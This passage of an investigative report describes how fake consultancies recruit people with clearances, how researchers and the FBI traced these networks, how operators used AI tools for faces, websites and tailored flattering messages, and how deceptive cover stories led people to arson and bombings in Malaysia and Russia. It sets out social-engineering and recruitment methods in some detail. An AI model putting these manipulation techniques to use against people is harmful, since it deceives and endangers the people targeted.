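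Yeo was still taking a considerable risk, because the officer could have gone straight to the FBI, and Yeo would have lost his recruit and probably his freedom. The officer's answer would also have been unusually good evidence of whether a recruit like him would have refused to work for the real sponsor, although the money he had already accepted would have made a yes hard to interpret.

### Arrest, sentence and return to Singapore

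Published accounts of the arrest differ. Yeo and the prosecutors agreed that law enforcement officers stopped him when he landed, questioned him and eventually arrested him. The South China Morning Post reported that FBI agents at New York's JFK airport asked him on 7 November for a voluntary interview, and that he declined, boarded a flight, then got off and agreed to talk. In the Associated Press account, he was only on his way to board. His lawyer stressed that he had agreed to cooperate while he was still free to leave the country, and said that within hours he was "completely truthful". Whether he was truthful matters beyond his sentence, because much of the public record rests on what he told the FBI.

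On 24 July 2020 Yeo pleaded guilty to one count of acting in the United States as an agent of a foreign power without first notifying the Attorney General, which carries a maximum penalty of ten years in prison. Prosecutors did not need to prove that he had obtained a secret, because the crime is doing undeclared work for a foreign government. The Associated Press reported that the Justice Department believed he was arrested before he got any classified information.

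Judge Tanya Chutkan sentenced Yeo to 14 months on 9 October 2020. Dawn reported that she told him at the hearing she would punish him "for what you did, not what you think". Prosecutors said the usual sentence for such crimes was 30 months but asked for 16 because he had cooperated. Chutkan would have been inclined to give 16 if the Covid-19 pandemic had not made a longer stay in the Washington jail dangerous. He had already spent 11 months in custody.

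The United States deported Yeo, and Singaporean officers arrested him when he landed on 30 December 2020, according to the Singapore Internal Security Department's *Dickson Yeo* (2020). From 29 January 2021 the government held him under the Internal Security Act, which permits detention without trial. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Order of Detention Under the Internal Security Act* (2021) describes a front company that Yeo had set up in Singapore to cover his information gathering and recruitment. He advertised for writers on social networking sites and told them that the assignments were "research topics" for various foreign clients. It is unclear whether this was the company with the American firm's name.

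His handlers also directed him to apply for sensitive government posts in Singapore, where he could have read classified papers, but nobody hired him. The department concluded that he had passed on no classified information about Singapore. Its officers interviewed people he had approached, who largely corroborated his account. Those interviews are the only outside check on Yeo's word in the public record, and they covered his activities in Singapore, not the 400 résumés. The government released him under conditions on 14 December 2021 and let the last restrictions lapse in January 2025.

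### The five steps in the Five Eyes bulletin

In June 2026, the FBI seized a group of fake consulting sites. That month, the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about recruiters like Yeo. In *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, the agencies accuse China's military intelligence services of posing as consultancies, think tanks and human resources firms, and describe the method in five steps.

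Recruitment starts with a job advertisement for a foreign policy or defence analyst, on a networking site or a website for freelance work. Recruiters rank the résumés by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. Yeo did a simple version of this when he picked out résumés for his handler. He also approached people directly, which is how he found Persons 1 and 3. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* describes a shift from direct approaches to advertisements that bring targets to the recruiters. Besides saving time, advertisements attract applicants who have chosen the employer and expect to answer questions about their careers, whereas people who receive a flattering message from a stranger may wonder why they were chosen.

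An interview may follow, always online. The recruiter hides his identity and may ask about the applicant's government contacts or, if the applicant is in the armed forces, about their role, unit's activities and base or ship. Most of these would be ordinary questions from a defence consultancy. Yeo met the Army officer face to face and was in the United States when the FBI caught him. An interviewer on a video call from another country avoids that risk, so an intelligence service that works this way may no longer need people like Yeo to travel.

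The applicant then writes a trial report on a subject like China's relations with another country, defence in the Indo-Pacific or international trade. A competent student could write a passable paper on any of these from newspapers. The recruiter can learn from the exercise what the applicant knows beyond the newspapers and whether they ask who the client is. The applicant learns that the firm pays and that nothing bad happens. The request reveals little because genuine employers also set writing tests.

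The officer's paper on Afghanistan fits this description, though prosecutors didn't call it a trial report. The paper gave his opinion on a public question, and after he delivered it, a handler wanted classified material from him. *Singapore-registered firm used fake employees and recruitment methods mirroring foreign intelligence playbook* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, describes a more recent example. The firm offered a former US official US$500 for a writing test that barred him from using public sources. A candidate who can't use anything published has to draw on what he learned at work, which goes beyond a reasonable request for original analysis. CNA did not establish who was behind the firm, so the test may not have been written by a spy.

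Next, the recruiter says that the client needs more privileged information for further reports. The recruiter can then sympathise with the candidate's doubts and blame the demand on someone the candidate will never meet. At some point the conversation usually moves to a "more 'secure' platform", such as an encrypted messaging app. There, the job site's staff can't read the messages or end the conversation by closing the account.

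Yeo planned to name his sponsor when he asked the officer for secrets, whereas the recruiters in the bulletin keep referring to an unspecified client. They may be asking for less, since much "privileged" information is not classified and a consultancy could plausibly want it. Or the agencies may know less about the later stages of recruitment, because people who have just learned that they work for Chinese intelligence have strong reasons not to report it.

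Payment comes last in the bulletin, at a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report, with more for more sensitive material. The money often comes through an online payment service, from the account of someone the recruit has never met. Yeo's known payments of about $1,000 to $2,000 fall within the bulletin's range. One of his handlers gave him a bank card to pay his American contacts.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told The Record that the allegation was "entirely fabricated". The agencies published no case files or count of recruits with the bulletin, although they said they had identified people who had done this work and that prosecutions, job losses and cancelled clearances had followed. Yeo's guilty plea is stronger evidence that the method exists, because he used it and admitted the details in court. His case doesn't show how common the method is, and its close match with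 the bulletin isn't independent confirmation, since the FBI had questioned Yeo and helped to write the bulletin.

### Why anyone would pay for unclassified reports

The Five Eyes agencies say recruiters can combine unclassified information on policy, strategy and military bases with more sensitive reporting to form a "comprehensive operational picture". This may explain why an Army officer's opinion of a withdrawal that newspapers were discussing every week would be worth $2,000. The Record reported that an authority within MI5, Britain's domestic security service, calls a person's insights and contacts "pieces of the jigsaw".

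Suppose a foreign navy wants to know whether a destroyer will be able to sail in the spring. A sailor mentions in an interview for an analyst's job that his ship is in dock and his leave has been extended. An employee of a defence supplier writes a paper on supply chains and uses the late delivery of a certain pump as her example. A journalist writes in a paper on the defence budget that the ministry has put off some repairs until the next financial year. None of them has revealed a secret or knows that the other two exist. Someone who has all three accounts can conclude that the destroyer will probably stay in port, which its own navy would want to keep quiet.

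Yeo's account suggests that his sponsors compared answers from different recruits. More than once, all his handlers gave him exactly the same assignment, and he guessed that a central authority in Beijing was distributing research questions to different parts of the intelligence services. If he was right, other recruits were probably answering those questions too. An analyst can trust a claim more when several people who have never met make it separately, and where they disagree, he knows what to ask next. But Yeo was guessing about an organisation that he saw from the outside.

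Reports and résumés also help an intelligence service find and approach people. Four hundred résumés, mostly from people with clearances, show who works where and on what, which would be useful even if none of the applicants wrote anything for Yeo.

A weakness of the jigsaw argument is that it can make any disclosure look dangerous. Almost any fact might be a piece of some picture, and an agency that warns of the danger rarely has to show which one. Neither government has published evidence of what Beijing did with Yeo's reports, or whether anyone there found them useful. Some of the reports may have contained little that was not already in newspapers.

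One of the handlers offered Yeo more money for a permanent source of classified information, so he evidently wanted more than the officer's paper on Afghanistan. Yeo had paid only $2,000 for that paper, and buying it had let him get to know a Pentagon officer well enough to think of asking him for secrets.

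## How networks of fake consultancies are built and found

Dickson Yeo used only a firm or two to collect his 400 résumés. The operators whom researchers and the FBI have exposed since 2025 ran several firms at once, under invented names, and presented them as unrelated. A candidate who distrusts a headhunter in Colorado may still write to a research institute in Singapore, and if a journalist exposes one firm, the rest can go on advertising. But people who run several websites tend to build them with the same tools and host them in the same place, which leaves traces that a knowledgeable investigator can find in public records.

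### Smiao Intelligence and the four firms on its server

In early February 2025, soon after the Trump administration began dismissing federal workers, someone advertised "Job Opportunities for Recently Laid-Off U.S. Government Employees" on the Washington page of the classified-ads site Craigslist. The advertisement led to Wavemax Innov, which called itself a non-profit research organisation in Singapore. That May, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) linked the firm to four others. FDD is a Washington think tank that wants the US government to make such operations more costly for Beijing.

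RiverMerge Strategies offered advice on political risk and gave addresses in Colorado and Singapore. Dustrategy was supposedly a headhunter, and Tsubasa Insight a small policy consultancy in Tokyo. The remaining company, Smiao Intelligence, was a Chinese firm that built websites and registered trademarks, and it appears to have been real. FDD concluded that one or more people associated with Smiao had probably created the other four for intelligence purposes. Max Lesser, the FDD analyst who uncovered the network, had already told the press in March that it targeted AI researchers as well as former government employees (The Japan Times, 2025).

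The researchers first came across RiverMerge while searching LinkedIn for jobs in geopolitical risk, then looked up where its website was stored. Every website sits on a server, a computer that sends its pages to visitors, and each server has a numerical address on the internet. Some companies keep a history, called passive DNS data, of which website names pointed to which addresses. In this data, all five sites were on one server between 7 December 2024 and 14 March 2025, with no unrelated sites. The server belonged to Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Many customers often share one server because it's cheap, so an address with only five sites usually has one customer.

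All but one of the firms also used the same small Chinese email provider, an odd choice for a business in Colorado or Tokyo. Four of the sites shared a certificate, the digital credential that lets a browser set up an encrypted connection. In March 2024, Dustrategy's site displayed an error message in place of some of its content. The message included the name of the database table the site was looking for, and that name contained "smiao". This is stronger evidence than a similar design, which anyone can copy, because an outsider would have had little reason to put Smiao's name in a database hidden from visitors.

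Whoever built the sites copied much of their content. About 90 per cent of the code of Dustrategy's homepage also appeared in the homepage of Kforce, an American staffing company. Tsubasa Insight's site copied that of a Japanese life-sciences consultancy, and its code still contained that firm's name. Wavemax Innov took some of its self-description from RAND, the American research institute. It took its web pages from a roofing company in New Jersey, and its homepage still mentioned "Damage Roofing Repair".

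RiverMerge was more convincing, since a suspicious applicant who searched Colorado's company register would have found a company of that name, registered in June 2024 at the address on RiverMerge's website. But its client list consisted of sample logos that graphic designers had posted online, and the website's domain had been registered in Beijing a month before the company was.

Parts of the network changed or vanished in March 2025. Smiao's website went offline while Reuters was reviewing FDD's findings. Dustrategy removed case studies that described placing a geopolitical risk analyst and an AI researcher, and RiverMerge deleted its Colorado address. Whoever ran the sites seems to have learned of the investigation, though that is a guess from the timing.

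### What a shared server can prove

FDD made a very strong case that one party built all five websites. It also gave good reasons, beyond the copied pages, to think the four consultancies were not real businesses. A search of an Asian company database found no record of Tsubasa Insight in Japan or Wavemax in Singapore.

Linking the sites to Chinese intelligence is harder. Smiao built websites for other companies, so the four sites would probably share a server and certificate if it had made them all for a customer. That customer could have been an intelligence service, a private company that sells political reports, or a criminal who collects résumés to steal people's identities. The Chinese email provider and the Chinese comments in Dustrategy's code are evidence of where the builders worked or what language they used, but they don't identify who paid them.

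For this step, FDD relied on the network's resemblance to earlier Chinese operations, including Yeo's. The resemblance is real, but other services, including the KGB, have also used invented firms. FDD did not report any conversations with a recruiter, commissioned papers or payments to a recruit. Such evidence would have helped more than another technical link, because an ordinary job scammer has no reason to pay for an essay on trade policy.

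### A network that started in 2021

While investigating Smiao, FDD (2025) found a second group of firms, which it called the Foresight Network and described in September 2025. Its three main sites were Foresight and Strategy, International Affairs Review and the Institute of International Studies. All three were registered in China between December 2021 and February 2022, when many employers had moved staff to remote work because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Their email ran through one dedicated server. Two more firms, whose sites had gone offline, had published nearly identical job advertisements.

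In May 2025, Foresight and Strategy was still looking for a remote analyst with at least three years' experience in policy research. The advertised pay was more than $8,500 a month, according to Government Executive's *Suspected Chinese operation aims to recruit former feds with job postings*. One of the firm's advertisements appeared in Colorado Springs, which is home to several Space Force bases. When the reporters wrote to the addresses on the network's sites, most of the messages bounced.

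The sites were shoddy. Foresight and Strategy listed its chief executive as John Doe, and the Institute of International Studies had a partner called James Doe. The institute took its partners' portraits from the demonstration pages of commercial website templates, and the image file names still began with "law-firm". It copied its self-description from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a well-known think tank in London. Lesser told Government Executive that such operations need only "the thinnest veil of cover for that initial approach". The FBI's stings make this believable, since Hoffman seems to have needed little more than a letter. But nobody knows how many people looked at these sites and left.

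FDD could not say whether the network had hired anyone or even contacted a former official. It argued that three years of activity implied some return on the investment. This inference is weak because a simple website costs little to keep online, and a government office may continue a project for reasons unrelated to results.

Another site, Global Affairs Review, had nearly the same text as International Affairs Review, the same opening picture and the same apparently invented executives. But the two sites used different software and do not appear to have shared a server. The code of Global Affairs Review contained the name of an author based in Beijing. FDD called the connection between the sites unclear, but thought they might be part of a coordinated effort because an operative would be unlikely to plagiarise an obscure fake firm launched only three months earlier.

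An investigator who looked only for shared servers would have missed Global Affairs Review. A sponsor who pays for separate hosting, separate email and decent English could presumably run a network that no outside researcher would connect. The networks found so far are the careless ones, so we can't conclude from them that fake consultancies are generally crude.

These names stayed in use after they were exposed. Late in 2025, someone offered to pay a former senior State Department official for an assessment of US priorities in Venezuela, according to Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say*. The sender claimed to work for a firm named in research published that September on a network of fake companies tied to China. The operators may have assumed that their targets didn't read such research. An old name also had a domain several years old and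 past advertisements, which a new one would lack.

### The thirteen domains the FBI seized

On 10 June 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had seized thirteen domains and put warning notices on the websites. In its affidavit for the warrants, the FBI alleged that the operators had been creating fake firms since November 2023. Many had names like Centrik Global Consulting or Rightinfo Consulting, but two called themselves peace foundations, one for Indonesia and one for the Gulf. The alleged crimes were conspiracy to bribe current and former officials, identity theft and international money laundering.

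The operators advertised for a "Senior Analyst" or an "International Affairs Consultant" on LinkedIn and on freelance sites such as Upwork. They moved from advertisement to paid report to requests for inside information, much the same sequence that the Five Eyes agencies had described a week earlier. Some of the people who supposedly ran the firms were invented and had AI-generated photographs, while others had the stolen identities of real people. Recruits received contracts and confidentiality agreements, which the Justice Department said made the firms look legitimate. A confidentiality agreement would also have given a recruit a respectable reason not to mention the client.

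The operators paid through online accounts in the names of fictitious people and used cryptocurrency to hide where the money came from. FDD's *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026) adds that payments reached recruits through PayPal from foreign bank cards and accounts.

One of the firms borrowed names from *Anchorman*, a 2004 comedy. Lybrand reported for CNN, in *FBI seizes over a dozen websites*, that it carried testimonials under the names of the characters Ron Burgundy and Brick Tamland, while FDD described the names as those of the firm's staff. An American applicant of the right age might well have recognised them. An intelligence officer probably wouldn't have chosen these names, so they may be the work of a hired web designer who didn't expect anyone to look closely.

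The affidavit covers seven recruits, whom the FBI did not name. The operators asked for papers on US-China relations, Iran and the war between Israel and the Palestinians, and pressed for "insider" material. Lybrand wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had passed on classified information. One recruit sent a report to a contact at Rightinfo in 2024, according to News Made Clear's *CNN reports possible new website link in FBI inquiry* (2026), but it is unclear from the record what kind of information the report contained.

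The FBI's case is much stronger than the one FDD could make from public records. The FBI could describe what the firms asked for and how they paid, which makes an ordinary job scam very unlikely. Investigators can get records from payment companies and job sites, and they can interview recruits.

The FBI was more cautious about the sponsor. It believed that the operators, all overseas, were acting "wittingly or unwittingly" on behalf of the Chinese government. The operators denied that any foreign government was involved, but any who were unwitting could have been sincere and still wrong. Suppose a man in Jakarta answers an advertisement for a research manager. His employer gives him topics and a budget, and he hires retired American officers to write the papers. He tells them he works for a consultancy, and he believes it. The sponsor has then deceived him as well as the officers, and questioning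 him would not directly expose Beijing's role. Yeo was in a similar position while he was writing for what he took to be Chinese think tanks.

The phrase also suggests that the FBI was not sure what the operators knew, or did not want to say. Officials were less careful in the announcement. Roman Rozhavsky, who runs the FBI's counterintelligence division, said the sites showed how far "the Chinese government's intelligence services" would go. The Justice Department's headline attributed the sites to "suspected Chinese agents". An FBI agent swore to the affidavit, so its wording is the better guide to what the FBI could support.

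The published accounts give little explanation of why the FBI attributed the network to China. The Justice Department noted that the job postings related to topics of interest to the Chinese government, but most foreign ministries would be interested in Iran and the Middle East. The recruiters sought people with American security clearances, which narrows the possible sponsors to governments that want American secrets, but there are several of those. The FBI presumably has evidence that it did not publish. According to News Made Clear, a judge found probable cause for the seizure on 5 June, but that is not a finding of guilt, and no trial has tested the FBI's attribution.

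China's embassy told Reuters in June that the espionage allegation was a fabrication. In November, when CNN asked about the wider network, a spokesperson claimed to be unfamiliar with the matter and condemned "the so-called 'Chinese spy' narrative", NDTV reported. The embassy had answered questions about the Foresight Network in nearly the same way. A government would deny running such an operation whether or not it did, so the denials are poor evidence either way.

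The seizures took away the firms' websites but probably not much else. The FBI announced no arrests with them, and a recruiter already talking to someone on Telegram, an encrypted messaging app, could continue the conversation and register a new domain for a few dollars. FDD pointed out that Russian operatives rebuilt a network of false news sites within 24 hours of an American seizure in 2024.

### Counting domains, firms and people

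Lesser first published his list in November 2025. Most of the sites were still online months later, although many have since gone offline, according to *Китайски шпиони използват фалшиви обяви за работа* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. In November 2026 CNN reported that Lesser had identified more than 100 further domains with features similar to those of the thirteen.

The figure is uncertain. FDD's *Chinese Virtual Espionage Operation Targeted Congressional Staffer* (2026) calls the domains suspicious and says they share technical infrastructure, including servers. Outlook India's *The Spies In Your LinkedIn Inbox*, which reports CNN's findings, says officials have not confirmed that all the domains are Chinese fronts. Lesser warned that the list could include false positives, according to News Made Clear.

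Counting domains can also overstate the number of firms. An appendix to FDD's memo on Smiao lists 30 related domains on two servers. Nineteen belonged to supposed consultancies or headhunters, but fifteen of those sites were near-copies of three others. One copy's name differed from the original's by a single letter. The same servers also hosted a clone of a British video-game company's website and a site that offered to manage overseas employees. If the longer list of 100 domains is similar, the number of separate firms is well below 100, and some of the sites may never have recruited anybody. However, the count leaves out any front that its operators kept properly separate.

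CNN also reported on a site called Aspirify Consulting, which shared a server address with one of the seized sites for more than a year and had overlapping email settings. The strength of this evidence depends on who else was using the address. Large hosting companies put hundreds of unrelated customers on one address, so a match there means almost nothing. A match on a server with only a few sites, as with Smiao, is much better evidence. The overlapping email settings help a little, but customers of the same provider may share those too.

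In a May 2026 notice, the Singapore government listed Aspirify Consulting Pte Ltd among companies it may remove from the register. As News Made Clear noted, this doesn't connect the company to the website, because a front can take the name of a registered business that knows nothing about it, as Yeo's front did.

The largest numbers in this field are government figures for how many people were targeted, and FDD cites three of them. German intelligence reported in 2017 that China had used LinkedIn to target at least 10,000 Germans as possible sources. French intelligence, in a statement that FDD dates to 2019, said that Chinese operatives had tried to contact more than 4,000 French citizens through LinkedIn and other networks. British intelligence estimated in 2023 that Chinese state actors had approached more than 20,000 Britons on LinkedIn. FDD's later brief on the congressional staffer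 gives the British figure as "up to 20,000", which makes 20,000 a maximum instead of a minimum.

All three estimates count approaches rather than recruitments, and an approach may be no more than a LinkedIn request that the recipient deleted. William Evanina, a former head of American counterintelligence, explained the volume by saying that it was more efficient to send friend requests to thousands of people from a computer in China than to send a spy to the United States to recruit one person. Each request takes so little effort that a service can fail nearly every time and still find the method worthwhile, so a large number of approaches is weak evidence of how many succeed.

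Nobody has published what share of the people approached went on to write a report, or what share of those handed over something they shouldn't have. Yeo's 400 résumés produced one publicly known recruit. The FBI described seven recruits from thirteen sites without saying how many people had applied. National totals are also a poor way to compare countries, because a service that looks harder will find more approaches.

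### What AI made cheaper

An operator can set up a fake consultancy without AI. FDD found no sign of AI in the Foresight Network, and the builders of the Smiao sites copied and pasted most of what they needed. AI has made some parts of the job quicker and removed some of the mistakes that used to give these firms away.

Faces are the clearest example. A reverse image search, which finds other places a picture has appeared online, was enough to trace photos of the Institute of International Studies' partners to a website template. A newly generated face has no earlier appearances to find. The operators of the thirteen seized sites used AI-generated photographs for some personas and, according to Lybrand, AI-generated videos. They still copied pictures from real companies overseas, too.

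Text has changed in a similar way. A native speaker would notice the stilted English on Foresight and Strategy's site within a paragraph, but current language models don't write that way. RiverMerge published short articles on world events that ZeroGPT, a program for detecting machine-written text, rated as very likely AI-generated. That finding is only suggestive, because such programs fairly often mistake human writing for AI-generated text.

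There is better evidence for the use of AI in messages to targets. In February 2026 OpenAI linked a firm called Nimbus Hub to people whose operations it tied to Chinese intelligence activity. According to FDD's summary of the findings, these people had used ChatGPT to create a "social-engineering playbook" that could quickly produce flattering messages tailored to each recipient. This evidence is stronger because OpenAI could see what its users had typed, while FDD and job sites could not. People still chose the targets and sought the information, and the findings don't settle whether an AI system can hold the whole conversation itself.

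In May 2026 The New York Times reported that someone claiming to work for Nimbus Hub had offered a staff member of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party $10,000 for insights into American policy on China, trade and Venezuela. The staff member told his supervisors, who let him continue the correspondence to learn how the recruiters worked. FDD had identified the firm's website the previous November, and took the case as a sign that exposure alone had not stopped the operation.

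AI tools can now build the websites. On 30 June 2026 Bill Hayton, a China specialist, asked on the social network X whether a Singapore-based advisory firm that was approaching Western security analysts was a Chinese front. FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) followed up and found two nearly identical sites with similar hosting and registration patterns, plus a fourth that shared some of those patterns. All four dated from between March and June of that year, and their makers had used Lovable, an AI website builder.

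The fourth site was full of errors. It gave the registration number of an unrelated London charity, and telephone numbers that regulators reserve for film, television and advertising. Some publications it listed as recent had dates several months in the future. The staff page repeated one employee's job title in Chinese. An AI tool may have produced some of these errors, since made-up numbers and dates are common in sample text. The operators evidently didn't check the site.

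FDD said the evidence did not concretely tie the four sites to Chinese intelligence. Shared hosting and registration patterns connected the sites to one another, the same sort of evidence that had connected the Smiao sites before AI website builders were involved. The use of Lovable doesn't connect them, because anybody can use it.

Better software can't easily remove the evidence that links fake consultancies to each other. A language model can write a consultancy's web pages in a minute, but the firm still needs a domain, a server and a way to pay recruits, and the companies that provide these keep records. To avoid leaving a pattern, a sponsor has to use different companies, names and bank cards for every front. That takes time and discipline, which is probably why operators keep skipping it. Payments are especially difficult because the money has to reach a real person's account.

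Public records can lead a researcher from one suspicious firm to its neighbours, but someone has to notice the first one. Hayton noticed one in June 2026, and an ordinary LinkedIn search led to RiverMerge. FDD's memo on Smiao proposed that American counterintelligence create false profiles of former officials and wait for recruiters to contact them. It recommended warning the networking sites beforehand so that they wouldn't delete the profiles. A decoy who took the job could record what the recruiter asked for after the first paid report, which server records don't show.

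## Cover stories that led people to arson, bombing and killing

Dickson Yeo planned to drop his cover story before he asked the Army officer for classified documents, probably because no real consultancy would want them. His case suggests that, in general, a request succeeds when it makes sense within the cover story, so the story limits what a recruiter can ask for. A woman who thinks she is consulting for a shipping firm will write about its cranes, but she will probably call the police if the firm asks her to set fire to one.

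Recruiters who want a violent act from someone they have deceived have got round this limit in two ways, and people have died as a result. Some hide what the act is, so the recruit thinks it is harmless. Others describe the act truthfully but claim an authority, such as the police, that would seem to make it lawful.

### A prank show at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, in a departure hall at Kuala Lumpur's airport. According to DW's *The Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2018), he had seizures and died within two hours. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they thought they were taking part in a hidden-camera prank for television.

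The women's lawyers argued that both had earned money from similar pranks in shopping malls and airports in the preceding weeks, Gulf Times reported. According to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Kim Jong-Nam murder suspect 'hired for multiple pranks'*, a suspected North Korean agent paid Siti Aisyah. The court also heard that she had travelled to Cambodia for what she thought was more filming, Oman Observer reported in *Kim Jong Nam murder suspect ‘visited Cambodia for TV pranks’* (2018). After she was detained, an Indonesian diplomat said that she had received 400 ringgit, about $90, for the airport job and had thought the liquid was something like baby oil.

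Huong's lawyer showed the court a security video from Hanoi's airport, taken eleven days before the killing. In it, she comes up behind a Vietnamese government official and puts her arms around his neck, according to ARY News' *Woman accused in Kim Jong Nam killing played prank on Vietnamese official*. The lawyer said that North Koreans had recruited her on the "false premise" that she would make funny videos, according to BenarNews' *Video Shows Kim Murder Suspect Playing Prank in Hanoi, Defense Says*. He also produced a statement that her friend Nguyen Bich Thuy, a bar owner, had made to the Vietnamese police. It named Ri Ji-hyon, one of four North Koreans wanted in Malaysia, as the recruiter, the South China Morning Post reported.

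Prosecutors rejected the women's prank defence and called the killing "carefully planned and executed", according to NDTV. They cited airport footage of the women hurrying to the washrooms afterwards as a sign that they knew what was on their hands, though someone with oil on her hands would also want to wash them. In August 2018 the judge said the prank defence had not persuaded him. He found enough evidence to infer a "well-planned conspiracy" between the women and the four North Koreans, Courthouse News reported, and ordered the women to present their defence.

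No court gave a final ruling on what the women had believed, because the murder trial ended without a verdict. In March 2019 prosecutors withdrew the murder charge against Siti Aisyah without giving a reason, after lobbying by the Indonesian government, and she flew home. Three weeks later Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous means, and she left prison in May. The North Koreans had flown out of Malaysia on the day of the killing.

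The Hanoi video fits both sides' accounts, since a rehearsal for a prank would look much like a rehearsal for a murder. But it shows that Huong had already done something very similar to a stranger, apparently without hurting him, so she would have had reason to expect the same result in Kuala Lumpur. The rehearsals would have served much the same purpose as the trial reports that fake consultancies order.

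If the women were telling the truth, the cover story limited only how the attack could look. A prank show explained why a young woman would touch a stranger's face and run away, and why nobody could see the cameras. It could not have explained a knife, so the sponsor needed a weapon that fitted the story, and a few drops of VX could pass as part of the prank.

### Fires lit for a false police officer

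Phone scammers have directed people in Russia to commit obviously serious crimes, including arson. The fullest count is in *The police are already looking for you. I’m a scammer* (2025), an investigation by the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona. It counted 187 arson attacks directed by phone scammers between the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and January 2025. There were six in 2022, 89 in 2023 and 92 in 2024, including 65 within two weeks in December 2024. Over the same three years, Mediazona's count of arson attacks by opponents of the war fell from 71 to one. It also counted at least 47 attacks on polling stations during the March 2024 presidential election, when people poured dye into ballot boxes or set fire to voting booths.

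Most of these recruitments began as ordinary fraud. A caller claiming to work for a bank or the police warned the victim that thieves were after her savings and persuaded her to move the money to a "safe account". Most victims stopped talking to the callers after losing their money, but the callers offered those who kept talking a way to catch the thieves and get the money back.

Olga Morozova, a 77-year-old from Kaluga, had sent 800,000 roubles to such an account when a false investigator told her that the local military enlistment office was sheltering people who meant to fight for Ukraine. The investigator said that a fire at the entrance would cause panic and help the authorities catch them. Zhumagul Kurbanova, 66, thought that the fire she set in St Petersburg would expose the fraudsters. Her callers appealed to her duty "as a citizen of Russia", promised her a state reward of 50,000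 roubles and threatened her with a debt of a million if she refused. She went home expecting thanks. When two plainclothes officers knocked at two in the morning, she calmly opened the door and then learned why they had come.

The callers had official-sounding ranks, police emblems on their messaging accounts and forged identity papers. One encouraged a woman to look up his name online, which could have shown her that an official of that name existed but not that he was the caller. A caller could also vouch for the next one. Meduza's *At least 10 Russian military enlistment offices set on fire* (2023) describes a 53-year-old man who took out several loans on the callers' advice. Two weeks later, when he presumably no longer doubted that the bank was real, its supposed security officer put him through to a supposed agent of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

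When Eduard Ovcharenko, a sailor from the Far East, had doubts, the callers sent him a photograph of an order appointing him to a task "of state importance". The head of Russia's Investigative Committee had supposedly drawn up the plan. Ovcharenko then set fire to an enlistment office. Other callers had their victims sign non-disclosure agreements and threatened them with prosecution if they talked, so asking a relative for advice seemed like a crime.

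None of the convicted people whose verdicts Mediazona read had a clear anti-war position, and their character references included phrases such as "is a patriot" and "supports the President". Ekaterina Babaeva live-streamed an attack to her callers while her 17-year-old son threw the petrol bomb. Another of her sons was fighting in Ukraine as an airborne officer. The callers' claim to represent the FSB suited these beliefs, as the Stasi's dictionary advised, whereas an opponent of the war would have had little reason to help the FSB. In *Scammers, Saps, and Saboteurs* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the researcher Harry Stevens connects the callers' success with Russians' trust in the state. In a September 2024 poll, 63 per cent agreed that people should trust the security services.

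Most of this comes from defendants, who had an interest in saying that someone had deceived them. The details are still credible, because people in towns thousands of kilometres apart told similar stories, and judges in 26 of the 45 verdicts accepted that callers had deceived the defendant. Russian courts have been inconsistent about how far the deception excused defendants.

It is much less clear who sponsored the attacks. The FSB says that the callers "operate from Ukraine", according to Meduza's *Police blame Ukrainian scammers for wave of arson attacks and explosions* (2024), and Russian officials blame the government in Kyiv. Ukrainian authorities publicly distance themselves from the calls. Fraudulent call centres operated as businesses in Ukraine before the invasion, and Mediazona could not establish who had brought them into the war or on what terms. Stevens thinks it very likely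 that Ukrainian government agents carried out or assisted the attacks, but writes that nobody can confidently attribute any single one to Kyiv. The callers lied when they said they served the FSB, whether their actual sponsor was an intelligence service or a gang.

These cases put some strain on the principle that a request has to fit the cover story. Setting fire to a government building so that the police can arrest the people inside makes no sense to most newspaper readers, and the comments under Russian news reports were harsh. But it made enough sense to people who had spent days on the phone with nobody else to consult. One 82-year-old from Perm spoke to her callers at least 155 times in nine days. The request has to fit the story as the recruit understands it at that moment, and a patient caller can shape that understanding.

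That makes the principle hard to disprove, because after any successful request one can say that the story must have been good enough. It is more useful for predicting what recruiters will do. If it is right, they should have to add to the story or change it before they ask for something worse, and they should meet resistance when they ask for too much. Ovcharenko's forged order fits this prediction, as does the case of Vladimir Vaitzel, who refused to burn an enlistment office because he found the tale of plotting servicemen unconvincing. The fake FSB officer then threatened his family. The principle is limited because threats can make people comply even when the story fails.

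### Bombs that people took for tracking devices

In 2025 the requests became deadlier, and callers began to lie about what they were asking people to do, as well as who was behind it. In August, the FSB said that Ukrainian intelligence had sent five elderly women to deliver bombs disguised as household objects, supposedly to recover money they had lost, according to *FSB Accuses Ukraine of Using Elderly Russian Women as Suicide Bombers* (The Moscow Times, 2025). In another case the FSB described, a fake FSB investigator had cheated a 54-year-old woman out of more than three million roubles. She then took an Orthodox icon to the checkpoint of the FSB's building in Crimea, where a search revealed a bomb inside it, the Bulgarian newspaper Trud reported.

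On 13 November 2026 a car bomb in Moscow critically injured Sergei Zavorotny, a political analyst and former press secretary to a Ukrainian prime minister. The young woman suspected of planting it said in a video released by the FSB that she had thought it was a GPS tracker. According to Moskva 24's *Задержанная за покушение на Заворотного думала, что ставила GPS-трекер*, she learned of the explosion from the news and wrote to her handler, "Why did you deceive me like that?", and he told her to calm down. The FSB said that a caller posing as an employee of Russia's central bank had been working on her since July.

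In Sochi, people posing as FSB officers told a woman born in 1955 that she could help expose a traitor. They had her collect a "tracking device" to put under a serviceman's car. She took it home instead, talked to her family and called the emergency number, according to TASS's *FSB foils attack on Russian serviceman in Sochi, defuses 2-kg bomb* (2026).

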